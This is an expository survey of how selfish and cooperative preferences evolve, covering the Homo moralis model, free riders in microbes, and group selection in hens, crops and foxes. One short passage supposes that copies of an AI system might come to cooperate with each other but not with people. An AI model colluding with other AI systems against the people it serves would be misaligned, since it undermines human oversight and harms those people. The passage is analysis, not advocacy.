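The review *Evolutionarily stable preferences* reports that agents that maximise their own fitness prevail when preferences are hidden and matching is random. Agents can still adapt to the mix of preferences in the population, but an agent's own preferences can't affect whom it meets or how that partner treats it. This result is the best theoretical support for expecting selfish motives.

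Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, kept preferences hidden but let agents meet their own kind more often than chance would bring about. They allowed practically any preferences to compete, and one family stood out. Its members maximise

(1 − k) × (own payoff) + k × (own payoff if everyone acted likewise)

Alger and Weibull call k the degree of morality. An agent with k = 0 has purely selfish preferences, while one with k = 1 follows a version of Kant's principle to act only on rules one could want everybody to follow. Selection favours the k equal to the degree of assortment, which is the difference a − f from the previous section, measured when the mutants are rare.

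In the one-shot dilemma of the previous section, also called the donation game, helping lowers an agent's own payoff by c. If everyone helped, its payoff would rise by b − c. Giving these two effects weights of 1 − k and k, helping changes the agent's utility by −(1 − k)c + k(b − c) = kb − c. The agent therefore helps if kb > c, which is Hamilton's rule with k in place of r. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent with k = 0.5 helps because kb is 1.5, while an agent with k = 0.25 doesn't because kb is only 0.75.

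The value of k should match the degree of assortment because a rare mutant meets other mutants with a probability equal to that degree, and residents the rest of the time. Its expected payoff is a weighted average of what its action earns against the residents and against itself. Residents with the matching k already choose the action that maximises this average, so a mutant can at most equal their payoff.

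For example, suppose everyone helps and earns 2, and a rare free rider appears. If assortment is 0.5, the free rider meets a helper half the time and gets 3, and meets another free rider the other half and gets nothing. Its average is 1.5, so it dies out. If assortment is 0.25, it meets helpers three quarters of the time and averages 2.25, so it spreads.

Under the theorem, selection favours purely selfish preferences when assortment is zero, but usually not when it is positive. The donation game is an exception. If assortment is 0.25, an agent with selfish preferences and one with k = 0.25 both refuse to help, so selection can't separate them. Selection can separate them only in a game where a little more morality slightly changes behaviour, such as Alger and Weibull's game in which two partners contribute to a common project. Suppose each partner's payoff is 12s − s²/2 − x², where s is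 the total contribution and x is the partner's own. Two selfish partners will contribute 3 each, two with k = 0.25 will contribute 3.33, two with k = 0.5 will contribute 3.6, and two with k = 1 will contribute 4, which is best for both. In games like this, any positive assortment lets some mutant invade a selfish population if mutations produce a wide enough range of preferences. But if an agent's payoff doesn't depend on its partner, selfish preferences do well at any degree of assortment.

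Alger and Weibull also calculate the degree of assortment for several ways of passing on preferences. It is ½ between full siblings, the same as their relatedness, even if they get their preferences from their parents through upbringing instead of genes. If each child copies a parent with probability p and otherwise copies a random adult, assortment between siblings falls to p²/2. At p = 0.8 it is 0.32, just too low for siblings to help each other when b is 3 and c is 1. If new graduates bring their school's values into business, assortment between business partners equals the probability that a graduate teams up with a former schoolmate.

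### What the theorem leaves open about motives

The theorem only partly narrows down which motives could evolve, because selection can't favor one type over another that behaves the same way. Alger and Weibull acknowledge that no type is strictly stable if the range of possible preferences is wide enough. In the donation game, an altruist who adds k times her partner's payoff to her own also helps exactly when kb > c. In the common project, two such altruists also contribute as much as two agents with the same k. So even if selection has fixed how agents behave in these games, they may care about their partners, about doing what would be best if everyone did it, or about something else.

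In other situations, these motives can lead to different behaviour. Alger and Weibull give an example that Ariel Rubinstein suggested to them, which can be pictured as a job with two roles. If the partners take different roles, the leader gets 2 and the assistant gets 1. Two leaders get 0.5 each, and two assistants get nothing. In a country where everyone insists on leading, everyone gets 0.5. A selfish visitor will assist, because 1 is more than 0.5, and his partner will get 2. An altruist who maximises the sum of the two payoffs will do the same. But a visitor with k = 1 follows the rule that would be best if both partners followed it, so he leads at random 60% of the time. His partner gets only 1.1 on average, so the locals would rather work with the selfish visitor than with the moral one.

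The theory also allows one agent to have different values of k in different settings. Alger and Weibull expect the same person to be quite moral when dealing with relatives and quite selfish when dealing with strangers in an anonymous market. This is a reasonable prediction for settings that have lasted long enough for selection to act on them. But it doesn't determine which k the person will bring to a new setting, which is the most important thing to know when forecasting dispositions.

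### Care as a reliable mechanism

Another way to predict motives is to ask which mechanism would produce the required behaviour most reliably. The philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson did this for parental care in *Unto Others* (1998). Selection favours parents who look after their children, but different motives could produce that care. Parents might want their children to do well for its own sake. Or they might ultimately want only pleasure and freedom from pain, and help their children because they feel bad when the children are in trouble. Sober and Wilson saw no reason to think that real concern would be harder to evolve or use more energy. They argued that it would produce care more reliably, and that people therefore probably evolved some of it, alongside self-interested desires.

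Their best argument is that a pleasure-seeking mother helps her child because she believes it will make her feel better, and experience could overturn that belief. If she helps, feels no better and learns from this, she will be less inclined to help next time. A mother who wants her child to be well doesn't depend on that belief.

*Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (Stich, 2006) takes this argument seriously but rejects Sober and Wilson's three others. The first is that parents may sometimes notice a child's need without feeling distress. The second is that the distress must be strong enough to outweigh the pleasure of, say, eating ice cream. Stich replies that fear has the same problems, yet selection made the sight of a tiger reliably frighten people far more than the prospect of stubbing a toe. The third argument is that parents with both kinds of motive have a backup if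 one fails. Stich replies that backups use resources and that people evolved with only one heart and one liver.

Stich objects to the best argument because some things that work like beliefs aren't open to revision. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition hold that speakers follow grammatical rules they can't consciously inspect, and that false theories about grammar don't alter those rules. Some psychologists think infants' early assumptions about physical objects similarly persist alongside the better theories people learn later. The mother's assumption that she will feel bad unless she helps could be equally fixed. If so, disappointment wouldn't weaken it, and her self-interested motive would be as reliable as love.

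Stich doesn't show, or claim to show, that parents actually work this way. But Sober and Wilson offered their argument as evidence for real concern, and it isn't much evidence if a fixed assumption would have the same effect. The two mothers could still differ in new circumstances. If a drug took away all distress about her child, a mother who helped only to relieve that distress would have no reason left to help, while a mother who cared about the child would still have one.

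Apart from reliability, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that undiscriminating concern may have needed fewer resources than a mechanism for working out who deserves help. Suppose that helping leaves the helper better off by 1 on balance in 19 cases out of 20, because the recipient is a relative or will return the favour, and worse off by 1 in the other case. Over the 20 cases, someone who always helps gains 18, while someone who sorts the cases perfectly gains 19 minus whatever the sorting uses up. Undiscriminating concern does better if sorting uses up more than 1. But Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, argues that even if people do have real concern for others, there may be no purely evolutionary explanation for it.

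### What the models assume

Alger and Weibull's theorem assumes that agents play an equilibrium, in which each chooses the best action by its own preferences, as if it knew how common each type was and what that type would do. This assumption hardly matters in the donation game, because an agent gains kb − c from helping whatever its partner does. It matters more in the common project, where an agent that underestimates its partner's contribution will usually contribute more itself, and one that overestimates it will contribute less. If such errors are common, agents with the favoured preferences may not behave in the favoured way, and agents that follow a simple habit could outperform them.

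The theorem also treats the matching process as fixed, but people choose friends and business partners partly by what they can find out about them. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that the indirect evolutionary approach is incomplete without partner choice, because preferences affect who meets whom, and matching affects which preferences spread. If agents with a high k can find one another, assortment will rise and favour a high k still more. But assortment will fall if free riders learn to pass for them, and selection will then favour more selfish preferences.

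The theorem is also limited because it only tests whether a population can resist a few mutants. It doesn't show where a mixed population will end up or how long that will take. *The dynamic evolution of preferences* argues that making predictions requires models that follow the whole distribution of preferences over time.

The theorem's most important assumption for AI may be symmetry. It covers partners drawn from one population who could find themselves in either role, and Alger and Weibull leave asymmetric relationships, such as those between parents and children, as an open question. People and AI systems don't swap roles, and they don't inherit their preferences from a common source, as siblings do. If copies of one AI system dealt mostly with each other, assortment among them would be high, and under the theorem selection would favour cooperation among the copies. The theorem would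 give no such reason for them to cooperate with people, which is close to what Hendrycks fears. But it doesn't account for people deciding which systems to keep, and a later section covers models in which people's own preferences evolve alongside AI.

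## Laboratory evolution of microbes

Microbes offer the cleanest test of when selfish behaviour spreads, although they have no preferences and so can't test models of how motives evolve. Their cooperation usually takes a measurable form, such as an enzyme that cells release into their surroundings or a structure that cells build together. Researchers can turn a cooperator into a free rider by disabling one gene, then count the descendants of both types. They can run the same experiment in a dozen or more populations for hundreds of generations, which helps separate selection from luck. They can also control which cells meet, which in theory strongly affects whether free riders spread.

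### Free riders in *Myxococcus*

The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* hunts in swarms and feeds on other microbes. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. A small minority turn into hardy spores that can survive until food returns. Many of the others die, and the compounds they release may help their neighbours become spores.

Velicer, Kroos and Lenski (1998), in *Loss of social behaviors by Myxococcus xanthus during evolution*, studied 12 populations that had spent 1,000 generations in liquid, where social behaviour brought no benefit. All 12 had partly or completely lost the ability to move in groups (Velicer, Lenski and Kroos, 2002, *Rescue of Social Motility Lost during Evolution of Myxococcus xanthus*). In a 2000 study, the same three researchers mixed mutants with their common ancestor and starved the mixtures. Some of the mutants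 came from the evolved populations, and others carried known mutations in genes for development. All of them were bad at making spores alone, but in the mixtures some made spores at a higher rate than the ancestor. According to Michigan State University, where the team worked, the ancestor provides developmental signals that the mutants fail to make.

Free riding therefore arises easily, but the 1,000 generations in liquid hadn't selected for it. The cells lost social abilities they weren't using, and some of the mutants happened to be able to exploit cells that still had them.

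Once present, free riders have also repeatedly spread fast in laboratory experiments, and some of these populations then crashed or went extinct, as Schaal, Manhes and Velicer note in *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms*. Fiegna and Velicer described such extinctions in 2003. Selection doesn't prevent them, because it favors whichever type does better than its rivals, even if the population shrinks. Suppose free riders make up half of a population of one million starving cells, and 900 of the 1,000 spores that survive are theirs. Their share has risen from 50% to 90% while the population has shrunk to a thousandth of its size, and few cooperators will be left to provide the signals in the next famine.

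The advantage of free riding depends on circumstances even within this species. In *Short-range C-signaling restricts cheating behavior during Myxococcus xanthus development*, Hoang, Franklin and colleagues (2024) found that a mutant lacking a short-range signal made more than its share of spores only if the starting mixture contained enough normal cells. Schaal, Manhes and Velicer found that whether the same strains acted as free riders depended on how much food they'd had before they began to starve.

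### Changing the relatedness

Iron is often scarce for bacteria, partly because animals withhold it from the microbes that infect them. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* obtains it by releasing siderophores, molecules that bind iron and that any nearby cell can take up, whether or not it makes them. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* reports an experiment by Griffin, West and Buckling (2004) in which siderophore production evolved when the strains were closely related, as Hamilton's rule predicts. The same review adds that infections of this kind tend to be more harmful to the patient when the bacteria are more closely related, and so more likely to cooperate.

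The most thorough tests of relatedness use the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*. The amoebae live alone in the soil and eat bacteria. When they starve, thousands of them gather and form a fruiting body. About 20% die to build a stalk, and the rest become spores on top, where they disperse more easily. Joining the stalk is altruism in the strict sense. A free-riding strain puts more than its share of cells into the spores.

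Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues (2011), in *High relatedness is necessary and sufficient*, started 24 lines of amoebae from a single clone. They put each line through 31 rounds of growth and fruiting, starting each round with a million thoroughly mixed spores so that any new mutant would be among cells without the mutation. After about 290 generations, 19 of the 24 lines had evolved to free ride on their ancestor. In an average line, 31% of the amoebae could no longer make a fruiting body on their own, and in the worst line 69% couldn't.

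Those amoebae might have spread for a reason other than free riding, such as being better at catching bacteria. Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023), in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*, tested this by sequencing the lines and running a parallel experiment without the social stage. Without that stage, amoebae that couldn't fruit hardly increased, so their advantage must come from it, and free riding is the most likely explanation. The sequences also suggest selection, because one gene, *grlG*, had 15 different mutations across the lines, while each of the other 28 affected genes had one.

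To find out whether high relatedness is enough to protect cooperation, Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues tested how often mutation produces an amoeba that can't fruit. They grew 90 lines in which one randomly picked amoeba founded each new colony, so that selection could remove only the most harmful mutations. None of the lines lost the ability to fruit in nearly a thousand generations each, or almost 100,000 in total. By a standard rule of thumb, this puts the mutation rate below roughly 3 in 100,000 per generation with 95% confidence. *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds*, from Washington University in St. Louis, reports that at such a low rate, a colony that starts from one amoeba could grow to the size of a blue whale before free riders brought it down, though this is calculated rather than observed.

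Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, compared high and low relatedness in the fungus *Neurospora crassa*, using one variant that couldn't fuse with other individuals and one that could. Cooperation stayed high in the lines that couldn't fuse but fell in every line that could, because mutants appeared that invested less in the shared body and competed better when they fused with cooperators. As a result, spore yield in the fusing lines dropped to about a third on average.

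In *High relatedness maintains multicellular cooperation in a social amoeba*, Gilbert, Foster and colleagues (2007) estimated how much relatedness it takes to stop one free rider from spreading. The free rider was a slime mould mutant that has a disabled *fbxA* gene and makes few or no spores on its own. In mixtures with normal amoebae, it got more than its share of the spores at every proportion tested, up to 75%. But the more mutants a group contained, the fewer spores the group made. The mutant's fitness, which is the product of these two effects, fell below that of normal amoebae on their own once mutants made up more than about a quarter of the group. When the mutant is rare in the whole population, its relatedness to its group equals its share of the group, so it could invade only if relatedness was below about 0.25.

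Low relatedness doesn't always favour free riders, though. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness* (2010), Saxer, Brock and colleagues mixed eight wild strains of the same slime mould and kept twelve populations at each level of relatedness for ten social generations. One strain took over all twelve populations at high relatedness, and three strains predominated in all twelve at low relatedness. Free riding didn't explain the difference. Wild strains differ in many ways besides how much they cooperate, so relatedness can change which strains win for reasons unrelated to cooperation. The experiments that began with a single clone, or with a single disabled gene, avoid this problem.

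### Uneven groups in *E. coli*

The example with two groups of 100 showed that altruists' share can fall in every group and still rise in the whole population. Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler (2009), in *Simpson's Paradox in a Synthetic Microbial System*, produced the same effect in a test tube. They engineered two strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* with no history of living together. Producers constantly make a small molecule that passes through cell membranes and switches on a gene for antibiotic resistance. Free riders have the resistance gene but don't make the molecule. Producers also glow green, so a machine can count them.

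Chuang, Rivoire and Leibler grew mixtures with different shares of producers for 12 to 13 hours in the antibiotic. The free riders grew faster than the producers in every mixture. But mixtures that started with more producers grew much larger, and the correlation between the initial share of producers and the final size was 0.988. When they pooled ten mixtures, the overall share of producers had risen by an average of 10.5 percentage points across 19 trials.

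They had made these groups uneven on purpose. In a second experiment, they let chance make the groups uneven by diluting the bacteria so heavily that each of 288 small wells received only two or three founding cells on average. After the bacteria had grown, they pooled everything, diluted it again and repeated the process. Producers rose from 10% of the bacteria to more than 95% after five rounds.

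Such small numbers of founders are enough because each founder makes up a large part of its own group. With an average of 2.5 founders per well, relatedness is about 0.37, counting the founder itself as a member of the group, which is close to the value in the example with groups of 80% and 20% altruists. With an average of 200 founders, relatedness would be 0.005, and free riders would win.

Timing also matters, because the more productive groups lose their advantage if the bacteria grow until they run out of room. A group with 20% producers then ends up about as large as one with 80%. This is the crowding effect in Taylor's model of patches. Chuang and colleagues later used the same strains in *Cooperation and Hamilton's rule in a simple synthetic microbial system* (2010) to measure the quantities in Hamilton's rule, which is very hard to do in natural populations.

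### Coexistence in yeast

Free riders always do better than cooperators in the one-shot dilemma, but in baker's yeast, cooperators do better when they are rare. Yeast grows poorly on table sugar (sucrose) until an enzyme, invertase, splits it into glucose and fructose. Cells release the enzyme, and most of the resulting sugar diffuses to their neighbours.

In *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009) grew yeast that produced the enzyme together with free riders that lacked the gene for it. The review *Bottom-Up Approaches to Synthetic Cooperation in Microbial Communities* explains that the producers also had a defect that made them depend on added histidine, a nutrient, so the researchers could adjust how well the producers grew. Neither type eliminated the other, even in well-mixed cultures.

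Producers and free riders coexisted because a producer keeps slightly more of the sugar it makes than its neighbours get, and because extra sugar matters less to a cell that already has plenty. Suppose that a cell's growth is the square root of the sugar it gets. A producer keeps 1 unit for itself, but making sugar reduces its growth by 0.3. Both types also draw on a common pool. If there are so few producers that the pool is empty, a producer grows by 0.7 and a free rider doesn't grow at all. If there are so many that every cell gets 9 units from the pool, a producer grows by 2.86 and a free rider by 3. The two types grow equally well when each cell gets about 2.3 units from the pool, and the mix of types settles at that point.

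Game theorists call this a snowdrift game, after two drivers stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would prefer that the other shovel, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck. A rare producer benefits from its own production, so producing when rare is mutually beneficial, not altruistic. Gore and colleagues could also change the outcome by altering the growth penalty for producing invertase or the amount of glucose in the culture. Normal yeast makes little invertase when glucose is plentiful, so in effect it cooperates only when it competes with free riders. In a conference summary, *Games microbes play*, Gore reported that spatial structure always helped cooperation in this system, although a recent theory had predicted otherwise.

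The free riders may even benefit the population. *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit* (MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues, 2010) describes a case in which a mixture of producers and non-producers grew to a larger population than producers did alone. But Alvaro Sanchez and Gore found that mixed populations were less able than pure producers to withstand a sudden shock, according to Technology Networks' *Cheaters Lessen Colony Survival Under Stress in Yeast Experiment*. *Experimental evolution of yeast shows that public-goods upregulation can evolve* reports that when non-producers were present, populations with cells that overproduced the enzyme kept growing much better, and that higher production can evolve despite the non-producers.

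Crowding also affects the balance. In another yeast, *Kluyveromyces lactis*, one strain forms clumps that sink, and single cells of a second strain can sink with them by sticking to the outside. *Population density constrains coexistence of cooperative and cheating Kluyveromyces lactis* found that the single cells did well in dense cultures, where they often bumped into clumps. They had trouble persisting in sparse cultures, even though they divide faster than the clumping strain.

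### When cooperation comes back

Free riders can also change what selection favours in the cooperators around them. Manhes and Velicer exposed *Myxococcus* cooperators to continuous exploitation by a free rider, and one strain evolved to suppress it. *The Limits of Our Explanation* says nobody knows how the strain does this, though researchers suspect it makes an inhibiting substance. Suppression is better understood in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, whose cooperators release cyanide. The free riders can't make the enzyme that breaks it down. Velicer told Infection Control Today that bacteria can evolve behaviours that eliminate the advantage of free riding within groups.

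Lost cooperation can also return. The Max Planck Society's *Evolution of bacterial cooperation observed in laboratory first-hand by Max Planck scientists* (2003) describes how Velicer and Yuen-tsu Yu started with *Myxococcus* that had stopped being social and watched new forms of cooperation evolve. In a 2006 study by Fiegna and colleagues, even a free rider evolved into a superior cooperator. These reversals matter for the claim about stability because a population that free riders have invaded may not stay that way. But they depend on the right mutation arriving before the population collapses, and we can't tell from a few successes how often that happens.

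### Free riders as a means of reproduction

Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014), in *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, found that free riders can be useful. When *Pseudomonas fluorescens* grows in a tube of still broth, mutants appear that make a glue. Their cells stick together in a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Making glue slows growth, so mutants that don't make it soon spread through the mat, which weakens until it collapses.

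A mat cannot reproduce on its own, so Hammerschmidt and colleagues used its free riders as something like seeds. They let a mat grow for six days, collected only the free riders, and grew these for three days until some had mutated back into glue-makers. One colony of the most common glue-maker then founded the next mat. A line died out if its mat collapsed early, if the mat produced no free riders, or if the free riders produced no glue-makers. In a first trial, all 120 lines were extinct by the sixth generation, mostly because free riders hadn't appeared in time.

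In the main experiment, the researchers divided 120 lines into 15 populations of eight. Whenever a line died out, a randomly chosen survivor from the same population replaced it, so lines that completed the cycle reliably could multiply. After ten generations of mats, the evolved lines left more offspring mats than their ancestors had, but their mats contained fewer cells. The change thus benefited the mats but not the cells in them. The evidence for the loss of cells (p = 0.003) is stronger than that for the gain in mats (p = 0.039), which is based on only 14 populations.

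The most successful line had evolved a genetic switch. A defect in DNA repair made a run of identical letters in one gene prone to gaining or losing a letter, which turned the glue off or on. Cells could therefore change type far more reliably than by waiting for a new mutation. In a comparison treatment, the researchers removed the free riders and founded each new mat with a glue-maker taken directly from the old one. No such switch evolved there, although biologists would ordinarily expect this treatment to work better because it keeps cooperators together.

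Whether a trait counts as selfish can depend on how the group reproduces. In a mat that can't reproduce, a cell that doesn't make glue is selfish. But when mats reproduce through these free riders, the free riders are part of the life cycle, and a mat of pure cooperators leaves no descendants. The researchers imposed this life cycle, so the experiment shows only that free riders could have played such a role when multicellular life began.

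### How often nature supplies the conditions

The experimenters chose how the microbes mixed in nearly all of these studies, so the results are good evidence about causes. When researchers change only who meets whom, and cooperation collapses in one treatment but survives in the other, the mixing must be responsible. For the same reason, the results don't show how often cooperation collapses in nature. Free riding evolved in 19 of 24 slime mould lines because Kuzdzal-Fick and colleagues stirred together a million spores every round, and few wild slime moulds live under such conditions.

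Gilbert and colleagues measured relatedness in the wild by collecting fruiting bodies in Virginia, mostly from deer dung. In one set of 75 fruiting bodies, 69 contained a single clone, and average relatedness was 0.975, far above the 0.25 at which the *fbxA* mutant could no longer invade. They also made a more general calculation for a free rider that never joins the stalk. If a quarter of normal cells die in the stalk, such a free rider leaves a third more spores than normal cells when it shares a fruiting body with them. But if 92% of its fruiting bodies contain only its own clone, losing 3% of the spores in those is enough to cancel the gain. Even at the end of their estimated range most favourable to the free rider, it couldn't spread if it lost more than 16.6% of those spores.

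The prediction held in the field. Gilbert and colleagues grew 3,316 spores from 95 wild fruiting bodies, and every one developed normally. Free riders that can't fruit alone must be very rare there, though this test would have missed milder ones that fruit normally by themselves. Conflict between clones persists in the wild, however. *Reduced social function in experimentally evolved Dictyostelium* (2023) found that slime moulds became worse at competing within mixed groups after evolving under laboratory conditions that made some of their social traits irrelevant. Natural selection had presumably been maintaining that ability in the wild, where it would be useless if clones never mixed.

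Natural communities also contain other species, which most experiments leave out. In *Community composition drives siderophore dynamics in multispecies bacterial communities*, *Pseudomonas fluorescens* producers and free riders grew with varying numbers of other species. The free riders exploited producers of their own species at every level of diversity, but as diversity increased, free riders grew less well and producers grew better. Tests with only two strains may therefore exaggerate how well free riders do in nature.

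In yeast, by contrast, strains that don't produce invertase are common, making up about a tenth of all strains according to *The Upside of Slackers* (Meadows, 2010). Some of these may not live at others' expense, since yeast without invertase can also take up sucrose directly and digest it inside the cell.

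## Breeding experiments with animals and plants

In most of the microbe experiments, researchers chose which cells met, but differences in growth determined which types won. Animal and plant breeders also choose which individuals reproduce, using a criterion they set. This is called breeder selection, and it is the biological case closest to a developer choosing among AI models. An animal's fitness then depends on how well it scores on whatever the breeder measures, so a gentle hen can have many chicks while an aggressive one has none. However, the breeder may not be measuring the trait they actually want.

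### Muir's hens

Hens that share a cage peck one another, sometimes to death, and farmers often trim their beaks to limit the damage. William Muir, a poultry geneticist at Purdue University, tried to breed hens that could live together with their beaks intact. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns. Muir housed the daughters of each rooster together and kept or rejected each family as a whole. Each cage held nine hens, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, a review of such experiments.

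| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within a year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per day from each living hen | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per year for each hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival had come by the third generation, while the rate of laying kept rising by about 4 percentage points a generation. Egg production rose mainly because the hens lived longer. If they had lived 348 days but laid at the old rate, they would have produced about 181 eggs each, roughly three fifths of the increase from 91 to 237.

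Muir also kept an unselected control line in one-bird cages, where 9.1% died in a year. By the sixth generation, his selected hens survived in communal cages about as well as the control hens did alone. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of breeding from that of housing, and conditions on the farm could have changed between generations. It is better to compare lines kept in the same kind of cage. Durham (2009), in *Breeding Gentler Laying Hens that Still Produce Eggs to Industry Standard*, gives annual mortality for three lines in communal cages: 20% for the selected line, 54% for the control line and 89% for a commercial line. Since the selected line descended from the control line, the difference between them is good evidence that Muir's selection worked.

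The commercial figure is harder to interpret because that line had a different ancestry and may have differed in many other ways. Durham's stronger evidence comes from a commercial line in which breeders greatly increased egg production over more than 20 years. During that time, deaths from aggression and cannibalism among its birds with untrimmed beaks rose about tenfold.

Popular accounts usually describe a neater experiment. According to the introduction to Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), an interview with Muir, he bred one line from the most productive hen in each cage and another from all the hens in the best cages. After several generations, six of the nine hens in a cage from the first line were dead and the three survivors had plucked each other bare, while the second line thrived. The description of the second line matches Muir's 1996 results, but the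 description of the first is doubtful. In his summary of the experiment, he mentions only the group-selected line and the unselected control. He also explains in the same interview that egg breeders couldn't tell which hen in a shared cage had laid which egg, so they moved the hens into individual cages to test them.

### How scoring individuals can favour pecking

Geneticists distinguish a gene's direct effect on its bearer's output from its associative, or social, effect on the output of others. *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* explains that older breeding theory ignored social effects. Breeders estimated an animal's genetic merit by combining its own record with its family's average, whether the animals lived alone or in groups.

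Suppose a gene variant makes a hen peck others away from the feeder. She lays 10 more eggs a year, and each of her eight cage mates lays 5 fewer. A breeder who scored each hen separately would find her 15 eggs ahead of her cage mates and breed from her. Once every hen carried the variant, each would gain 10 eggs from her own pecking and lose 40 because of the others' pecking. A breeder who scored whole cages would reject the variant from the start, because even one hen with it lowers her cage's output by 30 eggs.

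Housing relatives together changes the result even if the breeder scores hens individually. A pecker's sisters are more likely than other hens to be peckers too, so a hen that carries the variant is more likely to be pecked, which lowers her own score. If r is the relatedness between cage mates, carrying the variant changes a hen's expected output by 10 − 40r compared with hens that don't carry it. Among half-sisters (r = ¼) the variant makes no difference to expected output, and among full sisters (r = ½) individual scores would favour the gentler hens. This is Hamilton's rule applied to a harm. Muir makes the same point about clones, for which selecting the best individuals is equivalent to selecting the best groups.

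Testing hens in individual cages has a different weakness. A hen caged alone has no neighbours to peck, so the test neither directly rewards pecking nor penalises it. Aggression can then increase by chance, or because some genes that raise output also make hens more aggressive. This may explain the tenfold rise in deaths.

Muir had seen a clearer case of selection rewarding harm as a graduate student working on flour beetles. He told Prosocial World that he had selected beetles for surviving in groups on very little food. They evolved to grow faster, which let them pupate first and then eat the slower beetles while these were still pupae. This account is his recollection and includes no figures. The result led him to try the experiment with hens.

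### Selecting whole populations of beetles

Michael Wade had already shown that selecting groups could work. In *Group selections among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976), he selected among whole populations of flour beetles. Every 37 days he compared the number of adults in each population, selecting for large populations in one treatment and small ones in another. According to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*, selecting individuals was not effective, but selecting groups was effective in both directions, even though Wade had put the groups together at random.

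The response in both directions shows that group selection doesn't always favour cooperation. A breeder who wants small populations will favour whatever keeps numbers down, which in flour beetles can include eating the young. Choosing the best cages in Muir's experiment produced gentler hens because pecking lowered the score he used.

The same review describes an experiment in which Charles Goodnight tried to increase the leaf area of *Arabidopsis*, a small weed that geneticists use. Breeding from groups of plants with a large leaf area worked, but breeding from individual plants with a large leaf area didn't, probably because genes that enlarged a plant's own leaves also made its neighbours' leaves smaller. The largest plants had grown large partly by suppressing their neighbours, and their offspring, grown side by side, would have suppressed one another.

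According to Prosocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, Goodnight reviewed the laboratory experiments on group selection and concluded that all of them had found it effective. These experiments provide little evidence about what happens in nature. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* lists the conditions under which group selection works best: small groups, closely related members, little movement between groups, and no survivors from failed groups to breed elsewhere. Most biologists think this combination is very rare in the wild, but a breeder can arrange it. Muir says he realised that every theoretical objection to group selection could be overcome on a farm. He adds that groups of unrelated animals respond poorly, which fits the mathematics better than it fits Wade's success with random groups.

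### Crops that compete with themselves

Farmers care about the yield of a field, but plant breeders often begin by selecting individual plants. Weiner (2019), in *Looking in the Wrong Direction for Higher-Yielding Crop Genotypes*, argues that plants selected while competing with other plants are likely to have selfish traits that can lower the whole population's yield.

His main example is height. A tall cereal plant shades its neighbours, but it has to build a longer stem. Suppose every plant in a short field yields 10 units of grain. A single tall plant in that field spends 2 units on its stem and takes light worth 4 units from the plants around it, so it yields 12. If all the plants are tall, no plant gains any light and each yields 8. A short plant among them might yield only 5. A plant therefore yields more by being tall in either field, even though a field of short plants yields more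 than a field of tall ones. The payoffs have the same form as the one-shot dilemma.

Shorter varieties were the main innovation in cereal breeding behind the Green Revolution of the 1960s, the rapid rise in harvests in many poorer countries. The agronomist C. M. Donald had argued that breeders should look for a "communal" plant, one that competes weakly and does well among its own kind. In Weiner's view, breeders applied this advice too narrowly, only to height. Roots can compete as well. In western China, spring wheat varieties from a century ago had branching roots near the surface, where they competed for rain and melting snow. Newer, higher-yielding varieties have straighter roots that reach deeper water, which the older ones left unused.

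Breeders found some of these improvements by accident. Maize breeders, Muir says, judged whole rows of related plants because single plants varied too much to give a reliable score. In doing so, they also selected plants that grew well together. One egg company copied the method by testing half-sisters in shared housing, and according to Muir it became the largest producer in the United States.

Weiner's article is an opinion piece in which he mostly criticizes attempts to improve basic processes such as photosynthesis. He argues that these attempts fail because natural selection has probably already improved traits that help both the plant and the field. Breeders therefore make their largest gains by changing traits that help the individual plant at the field's expense. Their successes show that natural selection left many of these selfish traits in crops. But because selfish traits are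 overrepresented among those successes, they don't show that most plant traits are selfish.

### The Siberian foxes

The egg and crop breeders mostly selected for output, and aggression rose or fell as a side effect. Dmitry Belyaev, a Soviet geneticist, selected for behaviour itself. In the late 1950s he started with 30 male and 100 female silver foxes from Soviet fur farms. He put a hand into each fox's cage and bred from the foxes that responded less fearfully. In the usual account, ten generations turned wild foxes into animals that craved human attention, and some of them also developed floppy ears, curled tails and white patches.

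Biologists call this set of changes the domestication syndrome. If selecting for tameness produced it, breeders would be changing much more than the behaviour they selected for. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, dispute both the foxes' reported origin and the evidence for the syndrome.

Belyaev's foxes descended from farmed foxes on Prince Edward Island, in eastern Canada, where farmers had bred them for their fur since the 1880s. In 1928 a promoter of the industry supplied 65 pairs to start fur farming in Russia. When researchers tested the maternally inherited DNA of 24 foxes from the experiment, all of it came from Canadian foxes. Photographs from the 1920s show some of the island's foxes behaving calmly around people, and Belyaev chose exceptionally calm animals as his founders. The island's foxes also had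 white patches and occasionally floppy ears decades before Belyaev's experiment began.

Most of the other physical changes were uncommon even among the selected foxes:

| | Selected foxes | Unselected foxes |
|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% |

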